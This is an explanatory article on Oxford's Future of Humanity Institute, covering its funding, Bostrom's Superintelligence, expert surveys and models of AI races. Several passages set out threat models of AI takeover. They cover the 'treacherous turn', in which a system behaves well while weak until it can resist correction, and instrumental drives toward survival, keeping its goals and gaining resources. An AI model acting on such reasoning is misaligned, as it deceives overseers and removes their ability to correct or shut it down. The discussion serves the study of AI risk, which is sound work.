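# The Future of Humanity Institute's work on AI strategy and governance, and its closure in 2024

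## The institute, its funding, and what macrostrategy and AI governance mean

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially technologies that might transform humanity or end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its best-known work is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about the danger from machines far more capable than people. In 2017 FHI started a team on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and left the university in 2021. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, restricted the institute's hiring and fundraising. Former staff and the university explain the closure differently.

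Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in January 2006 and stayed to the end, wrote the fullest account of it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He describes the text as an oral history by some of FHI's members and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI published it and deposited it in Oxford's archive four days before the closure (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). It is a good source for dates, sums and the staff's own reasons, and funders' records confirm much of it, but it gives only one side of the quarrel with the faculty. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), the main journalistic account, relies largely on interviews with former staff, so it does not independently confirm Sandberg's account where the two agree.

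### Founding and place in the university

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future of technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it reached Bostrom through the James Martin 21st Century School, an interdisciplinary body now called the Oxford Martin School. According to Ough, Bostrom's share was enough to pay a few people for three years. FHI took offices in Littlegate House, which it shared at first with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

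Oxford's descriptions of the institute's two affiliations varied. The University of Oxford, in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), placed FHI in the Faculty of Philosophy and called it an associate of the Oxford Martin School. Five months later the School, in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), described itself as FHI's parent organisation.

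The faculty had more influence over FHI's daily administration. FHI was a unit of the university, not a charity or company of its own. Faculty staff interviewed its job candidates, its grants went into a faculty account, and the faculty decided whether to renew its contracts. The faculty kept these powers when outside donors replaced the Martin School as FHI's main funder.

### The basic terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a clear example. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed few. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to estimate an upper bound on the rate at which natural hazards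 would drive humans extinct. Sandberg takes the result as a strong case that human-made risks are larger. The bound covers only natural risks, and estimates of human-made risks rest on much weaker evidence because there is no record of past cases to count.

A *crucial consideration* is a fact or argument that would radically change which course of action looks best. One of Sandberg's examples is a person who discovers that they have been holding the map upside down. They would realize that they had been carefully walking the wrong way, whereas learning that the road is two miles longer than expected would only require them to adjust the plan.

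*Macrostrategy* is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term outcomes. FHI adopted the word only in its later years, but Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" already shows the method. It starts from the goal of maximizing total wellbeing across all future lives. That goal seems to give a strong reason to want humanity to spread through space quickly, because energy and matter are wasted until someone uses them. Bostrom then considers the chance that humanity dies out before it spreads.

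Suppose, for illustration, that the settled future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. A century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that value. One extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth, which is 100,000 times as much. By this calculation, safety matters far more than speed, and existential risk is a crucial consideration for anyone who initially wanted rapid expansion. The ratio depends on the ethical premise, so people who give little weight to those not yet born, or who discount the distant future steeply, need not accept it.

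*AI governance* is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. One example would be a law requiring developers to let outside inspectors test a system before release. Sandberg writes that FHI took up the subject because a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since someone would still have to make sure developers used it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reproduces an early example from before the 2017 team, the proposal for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, with the long-term effects of AI in mind.

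Whether faster AI progress would be good is a question in macrostrategy. To answer it, a researcher compares whole futures. Faster progress might bring cures and defences against other dangers sooner, but it would leave fewer years to learn how to control the systems. The researcher can judge which direction is better without mentioning any law or agency.

One question in AI governance is who should be allowed to train which systems, and who checks. A usable answer specifies an authority, the systems that need its permission, and a way to detect developers who do not ask for it. The relevant evidence comes from law, political science and the history of other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons.

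AI governance, the work on rules, depends on macrostrategy, the work on direction. Even a well-drafted licensing scheme that delayed every developer by two years would do harm unless slower progress is safer. The two kinds of work also need different skills, and FHI began with only those for macrostrategy. Its largest funder came to be Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy praised *Superintelligence* as the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, but one of its reservations was that FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.

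### Funding up to 2018

The table lists the main sums. Amlin was a reinsurance company. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, then based in Boston, that in 2015 distributed money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The European Research Council funds academic research for the European Union.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Martin School | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
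| 2012–2014 | Martin School, Future of Technology programme | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Systemic risk from insurance models |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI strategy, policy and safety |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions about uncertain catastrophic threats |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | Reserves and new staff |
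| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434 | AI risk, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |

Sandberg reports that 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These percentages are based on a total of about £4.2 million, which excludes the two awards of 2015 and an earlier EU project on human enhancement, so they overstate how much FHI depended on the Martin School. By early 2017 FHI's income was about £1 million a year and, according to Open Philanthropy, came mostly from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict.

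Much of FHI's early funding was tied to specific topics. In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The Amlin contract is a later example. Insurers relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk, so an error in one model could hurt many firms at once, and Amlin wanted to know how serious the danger was. The collaboration produced a white paper, which *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (Oxford Martin School, 2015) describes as the work of a group of 30 academics and practitioners. Sandberg considers the research useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which passed it on to another Oxford institute.

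The 2015 grants were closer to FHI's own interests. The largest award listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is $1.5 million to Bostrom for a strategic research centre on AI. The university announced the same award as £1 million shared with Cambridge. Sandberg's total of $1.8 million for FHI researchers probably includes smaller grants to Owain Evans, for work on inferring human preferences from imperfect human choices, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, for work on which AI safety research to fund first. The European grant funded a search for a better approach than the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back from a possibly dangerous activity until science has settled the doubts. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom objected that the research needed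 to settle the doubts can itself be dangerous, as with experiments in altering the climate. Machine intelligence was one of the project's three case studies.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant matches Sandberg's rounded figure of £1.6 million. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. The larger reserves would cover a little over a year's spending and let the institute make job offers without waiting for the result of a grant application.

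The £13.3 million grant that Sandberg describes for 2018 was a maximum. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement said "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and the rest contingent on hiring, and called it the largest donation in the faculty's history. *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy's page for the July 2018 award, gives the ceiling as £13,428,434 over three years. The funder revised the page five times up to January 2021, which may account for the small difference. The same page puts the money committed at $12,250,810, or somewhat over £9 million at the exchange rates of those years, so FHI never spent a large part of the grant. In all, Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, including several after 2018, totalling about $20.4 million.

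The largest portions of the 2018 award were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Under its terms, FHI had to recruit to receive the full amount, and recruitment went through the faculty.

### Working model and size

Bostrom wanted to free his researchers from ordinary academic demands. They did not have to teach, Ough reports, and the pressure to publish in journals eased over the years. That pressure was strong at first, when the small group produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg recalls very few planning meetings, since most meetings were for discussing ideas.

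FHI chose subjects where it thought a small group could make the most difference. From 2016 its website listed three criteria: a question had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to make progress on it. Sandberg describes FHI as a kind of greenhouse. Its researchers would notice a topic early, show that research on it could make progress, attract other people to it, and move on once the field was established.

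Human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve human abilities, went through this cycle first. It dominated the institute's early years, but by about 2010 the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and the likely effects of enhancement looked minor compared with those of AI, so most of the institute moved on to other topics. Sandberg says GovAI left in 2021 because of the faculty's restrictions, though its departure looks like another case of the institute handing on a mature field.

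This freedom had drawbacks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded FHI, observed that junior researchers worked without much guidance from a senior figure, and that Bostrom himself did a substantial part of FHI's most important work. It doubted that more funding would increase FHI's impact proportionately. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not manage the change from an informal group to a larger organisation well.

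Contracts usually lasted two or three years. Sandberg says that dismissing anyone at Oxford is practically impossible, so a fixed term was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. He estimates that perhaps 30% of those hired received an offer to stay after their first contract.

With the new money, FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. In 2018 it started a scholars' programme, which offered early-career researchers two-year places, and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students. Sandberg says Littlegate House was most crowded in October 2019.

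If all 40 staff had been on contracts of two and a half years, 16 contracts would have expired each year, and at Sandberg's renewal rate about 11 people would have left. Fewer actually left, because several senior researchers stayed for a decade or more. FHI still had to keep hiring to maintain its size, and every appointment had to go through the faculty.

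## From existential risk to Superintelligence, 2009–2014

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, when FHI was still a small group working mainly on human enhancement. One chapter dealt with AI. Sandberg recalls that the risks from superintelligent systems, especially ones that could improve themselves, turned out to be a much larger subject than expected. The chapter grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2014.

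Others at FHI worked through the book's material with Bostrom. A study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, discussed the drafts, and its meetings led to papers on related questions. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first on AI, where participants could read an early manuscript. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, then a new company. FHI held a second Winter Intelligence Conference in December 2012, together with that year's conference of AGI researchers. Sandberg gives much of the credit for these meetings to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who joined through the Martin School's technology programme.

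FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Armstrong had already written a 2010 report for the institute, included in its *Archived Papers*, on utility indifference. This is a way of designing a system's goals so that it has no reason to cause or prevent some event, such as people switching it off.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered it somewhat likely that machines would surpass human intelligence this century, but he did not argue that a breakthrough was near. He also warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong, though he thought ignoring the subject would be a worse mistake.

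### Intelligence and goals

The book's central argument is that the first superintelligent system could take control of the world and use it for a purpose that leaves no room for people. The argument rests on five premises: two about the goals of intelligent systems, two about how quickly one system could pull ahead, and one about the difficulty of choosing its goals.

Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before *Superintelligence* was published. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly skilled system could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

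Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would understand what is morally right and therefore do it. Bostrom can accept that moral facts exist, and even that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them, because a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed for that understanding. The thesis fails only if skill at planning guarantees good motives. Even if it is true, it shows only that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible, not how likely engineers are to build one.

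The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will often have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers. People might try to stop it, and their bodies and cities contain matter it could use.

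These reasons depend on an agent's goals and circumstances. An agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. It might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners, and it might not need more intelligence if it had reliable advisers. It has the strongest reason to acquire resources without limit if it has advanced technology and no serious rivals. Bostrom concedes that rivals would complicate this argument in ways nobody yet understands.

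A modest goal does not necessarily remove the danger. In one of his examples, a system has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or another action served its goals better.

### The speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom models its speed with a formula:

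rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. The effort can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. He uses *crossover* for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined.

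In the first case, recalcitrance is a constant k, the system does all the work, and its effort O is proportional to its intelligence I. With suitable units, O = I, so dI/dt = I/k and I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.69k. If k were 12 months, intelligence would double every 8.3 months and grow a thousandfold in about seven years.

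If improvement gets easier as the system improves, so that R = 1/I, the formula gives dI/dt = cI while people do all the work at constant effort c. Bostrom sets c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for computing. When the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. At the crossover I equals c, so the total effort is twice what people supply alone, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. By the same equation, the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months after the crossover, the point at which it becomes infinite in the equation. Bostrom points out that physical limits would slow a real system before then.

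Later work showed that an AI system's capability can grow faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which capability, A, grows at a rate of A·log(A). The paper also argues that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time one system needs to produce its successor shrinks towards zero, and training runs and experiments take time.

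Bostrom had two main reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The world might already have enough computers to run a great many copies of the first human-level program, and that program might quickly learn everything in the world's libraries. The second reason applies to a system that reaches human level without having read much, whereas today's language models have already learned from a large part of the internet. He judged a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one. A takeoff can be fast even if recalcitrance does not fall, as long as effort grows sufficiently faster than recalcitrance.

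### Decisive strategic advantage and the choice of goals

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one project dominate the world. Whether a project gains one depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom looked at six races between the great powers, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up was one to 60 months behind. With such gaps, a takeoff of a few days would probably be over before the second project began its own, while a takeoff lasting decades would probably include several projects at once.

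The medium case is less obvious. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, reaches its crossover only in month 15. The takeoffs overlap, but the leader still has three months in which it could disable its rival.

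The leader must also keep its lead and choose to use it. Rivals can copy ideas or hire away staff, and a government can seize a project. Bostrom suggests that an AI system would have fewer leaks than a company, because its parts need not have interests of their own. If no project gets far enough ahead, the world ends up with many powerful systems. He devotes a chapter to the problems of such a world, such as wages falling below what people need to live on.

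The remaining premise is that it is hard to give a system the goals one wants. An engineer must express the goal in terms a computer can use, and nobody knows how to do this for happiness or justice. Simple substitutes go wrong, as in the book's example of a system whose goal is to make people smile, which paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Calculating pi is much easier to specify as a goal than human values are, so an AI with an inhuman goal may be easier to build than a benevolent one.

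Testing might not reveal that a system has the wrong goal. While it is weak, such a system has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the *treacherous turn*. The danger is greatest if developers have only one chance to get the goal right, which depends on a rapid takeoff or a decisive strategic advantage. If the system improved slowly and people could correct each version, they would have many chances. Bostrom reviews possible solutions, such as confining the system or having it learn human values from evidence, and finds none ready for use.

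### Which technologies should come first

FHI's later research on AI strategy built mainly on the chapters of *Superintelligence* about competition between projects and what humanity should do. One idea in those chapters is *differential technological development*, the principle that humanity should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that protect against such risks.

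Policy can influence when a useful technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then, even if the technology will come eventually whatever one government or funder does. Bostrom accepts that it may be inevitable in this sense, as long as research continues.

The order in which technologies arrive matters because some can reduce the dangers of others. Suppose that advanced nanotechnology carries a 5% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 10% risk, and that a well-controlled superintelligence could make nanotechnology safe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both dangers, a combined risk of 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first, the risk is 10%.

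The 10% should fall if researchers have more time to work on control, which weakens the apparent case for building superintelligence quickly. Bostrom therefore distinguishes *state risks*, which accumulate while the world stays in some condition, from *step risks*, which come with a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk while countries keep nuclear weapons, so shortening that period reduces the total danger. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, and hurrying through it does not necessarily make it safer, just as running through a minefield is not necessarily safer than walking.

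Bostrom applies the principle to computer hardware and concludes that faster progress there is probably undesirable. It would bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. It would also make a rapid takeoff more likely and let less skilled groups make up for poor software with computing power.

Whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, is a harder case. An emulation might have the advantage of keeping human motives. But the research might first produce an AI that borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any person, a type Bostrom considers less safe than AI designed from scratch. Even if emulation came first, humanity might still face the risks of AI later. Bostrom was thus questioning work that FHI itself had encouraged by publishing a roadmap to emulation in 2008.

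The best speed also depends on whose interests count. Most people alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously, so they may gain from an early superintelligence even at considerable risk. Bostrom calls this the *person-affecting perspective*. The *impersonal perspective* gives equal weight to people who do not yet exist, and it favours caution for the reason he gave in "Astronomical Waste".

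### Competition and collaboration

A race dynamic exists when the developers of one project fear that another will overtake it. They then have a reason to spend less time on safety, since an extra month of testing could lose them first place. This is true even if the rival doesn't exist, as long as the developers believe it does. A larger number of projects tends to make the problem worse by narrowing the gaps between them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman explored this relationship in a formal model in 2013. Having a single project removes the pressure to race but gives the people who control it enormous power.

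Governments could change the number of projects. Bostrom expected that a powerful state that saw a takeoff coming would nationalize the projects on its territory and might steal or destroy foreign ones. But he thought states might fail to notice in time, because AI research needs little visible equipment, an ordinary software company can serve as a front, and officials may avoid a subject that respectable scientists dismiss. He concluded that private individuals would have the most influence if states remained inattentive, so they might sensibly plan for that case even if they thought it less likely.

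Bostrom argues that collaboration would reduce the need for haste, leave more resources for safety and make violent conflict less likely. Researchers could also share ideas about control, and more people would receive the benefits.

A numerical example, which is not from the book, shows when rivals would agree to a joint project. Suppose two equally matched countries face a 30% chance of catastrophe if they race to build superintelligence and a 10% chance if they work together. Racing gives each country a 35% chance of controlling everything, while the joint project gives each a 90% chance of controlling half. Even for a country that values half only half as much as the whole, the expected value of joining is 45% of the value of full control, compared with 35% for racing. Bostrom thinks the real advantage of joining would be larger, because superintelligence could produce so much wealth that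 a small share would satisfy almost any ordinary human wish.

But if one country expects an 80% chance of winning the race, racing gives it a 56% chance of controlling everything. It may prefer to race unless it highly values a guaranteed share.

Past collaborations are only a partial guide. The International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider succeeded, but countries collaborated on them mainly to share costs, and neither project had comparable military importance. Bostrom's closer parallel is the 1986 Reykjavík summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. During the Second World War the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid the project from its Soviet ally. Bostrom infers that countries may need a close and trusting relationship before they can share a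 technology of this importance.

Since a formal agreement was far off, Bostrom proposed starting with a moral norm. His *common good principle* holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could follow it and still make money, for instance by promising to share any annual profits above a trillion dollars with everyone.

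The principle is easiest to accept while nobody knows who will win. The Future of Life Institute published the same reasoning in its discussion of a similar principle, with a note that Bostrom had made the point in his book. Such a norm is easy to endorse, but it has no means of enforcement, and the eventual winner would have the strongest reason to abandon it.

### The early expert surveys

FHI also asked researchers when they expected human-level machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of participants at the first Winter Intelligence Conference, which received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The poll defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents gave the years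 by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and its sample self-selected.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked for the same three dates, but for a somewhat less capable machine, which would only have to match or beat an ordinary person in most jobs. They surveyed participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in the 2012 AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. The median dates exclude respondents who answered "never".

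| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups, 2012–2013 | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

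Participants in the AGI conferences, who were already committed to the goal of AGI, supplied 42% of the replies and strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. The medians for the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. The groups differed even more about danger. On average, AGI participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, while the most-cited authors put it at 8%. Across all respondents, the median probability of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was only 10%, rising to 75% within 30 years, so most did not expect the fast takeoff that Bostrom took seriously.

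The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and said that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the field's record of failure. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away. Only three answered, which was too few to tell.

In 2026, expected dates for human-level AI are much earlier. Sandberg noted in 2024 that later surveys had typically given shorter and shorter timelines, although *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed machine-learning researchers, still gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Some leaders of AI companies now expect human-level systems within a few years. If they are right, the 2012–2013 median was about a decade too late and the 2011 median about two decades. However,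 company leaders are not a sample of experts, and they do not all define human-level AI in the same way.

### Reception

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, Ough reports, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, said he had come across nothing better about the dangers of AI. Bostrom also spoke to a United Nations committee, in October 2015, about the risks that future technologies could bring. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI researchers responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences. Two FHI researchers, Eric Drexler and Ben Garfinkel, later questioned parts of the book's argument.

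Critics outside FHI challenged the premise about takeoff. A program that can rewrite its own code also needs data, computing power and the results of experiments, which rewriting does not supply. Good ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Recalcitrance would then rise, and a self-improving system might slow down.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replied that software improvements could plausibly keep accelerating progress even with a fixed stock of hardware, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past.

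The disagreement depends partly on two quantities in a model that Forethought discusses. λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With computing power held constant, AI efficiency grows at a rate proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Progress is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, and slower if β is larger. Bostrom had acknowledged in the book that nobody yet knew how recalcitrance would behave around the human level.

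## Papers on AI races, openness and unilateral action, 2013–2019

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why rival developers might neglect safety. Between 2013 and 2019, he and others at FHI examined this danger and several related ones in separate papers. Most of these papers describe situations in which several actors decide independently and the result is worse than any of them wanted.

### A model of an AI race

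*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

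*Enmity*, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

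Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They considered three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own capability; and every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

Suppose two teams have full information, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing one just below 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

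This stops when the leader's safety level is down to 0.4. To win, the follower would now have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower no longer gains by competing. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, a leader who is ahead by D chooses safety D/e, or complete safety if D is at least e. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity would cut the risk in this example from 60% to 20%.

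When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each must judge by its average prospects. Lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds a risk of ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1.

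The table shows the average risk of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. Adding teams can then reduce the risk of disaster if capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is less likely to win. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

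The researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a particular reason to cut precautions. But more information does not always increase the risk. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if each team knows both.

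Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity between teams through trust, shared technology and joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. They were more cautious about secrecy because it can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

The race also leaves the teams themselves worse off, according to a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and full information, the average safety in the table is 77%, and a team that does not yet know whether it will lead can expect a value of about 0.58. If both teams always took full precautions, each could expect 0.75. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to take full precautions, if they could enforce it.

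These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the first AI matters, that all teams feel the same enmity, that each team chooses its precautions once, and that teams know exactly how dangerous their own projects are. A team that underestimated the danger would probably take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

### Later models of the race

Later researchers modelled the race over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need a fixed number of rounds to reach their goal, and in each round they either pay for precautions or skip them and move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game, in which the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner has skipped precautions. In the basic version, unlike in FHI's model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, so the game suits a product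 that might ruin its maker better than a system that might kill everyone.

Work from 2026 supports FHI's finding on the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result that fits the case where each team knows only its own capability and the less capable teams take greater risks.

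Later work gives less support to the finding on information. The political scientist Robert Trager and two co-authors returned to the subject in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes, two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, probably because a firm will hold back only while it can see its rival doing the same. Teams in FHI's model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

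Researchers still use the 2013 model in arguments about policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it in arguing against a race between the United States and China, on the grounds that whoever is most willing to abandon safety may finish first. It also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy about capabilities might therefore reduce the pressure between teams, as in FHI's model, but make it harder for outsiders to restrain them.

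### The unilateralist's curse

The teams in the race model take risks because each wants to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group can also do harm when all its members want what is best for everyone.

Suppose five laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) that none of them publishes and a 41% chance that at least one does. With 20 laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes would be 88%.

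The problem arises because the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone, even though the group's average judgement may be quite accurate. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and it took only one person who thought it harmless. The curse can also work in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good, as with a veto in the UN Security Council.

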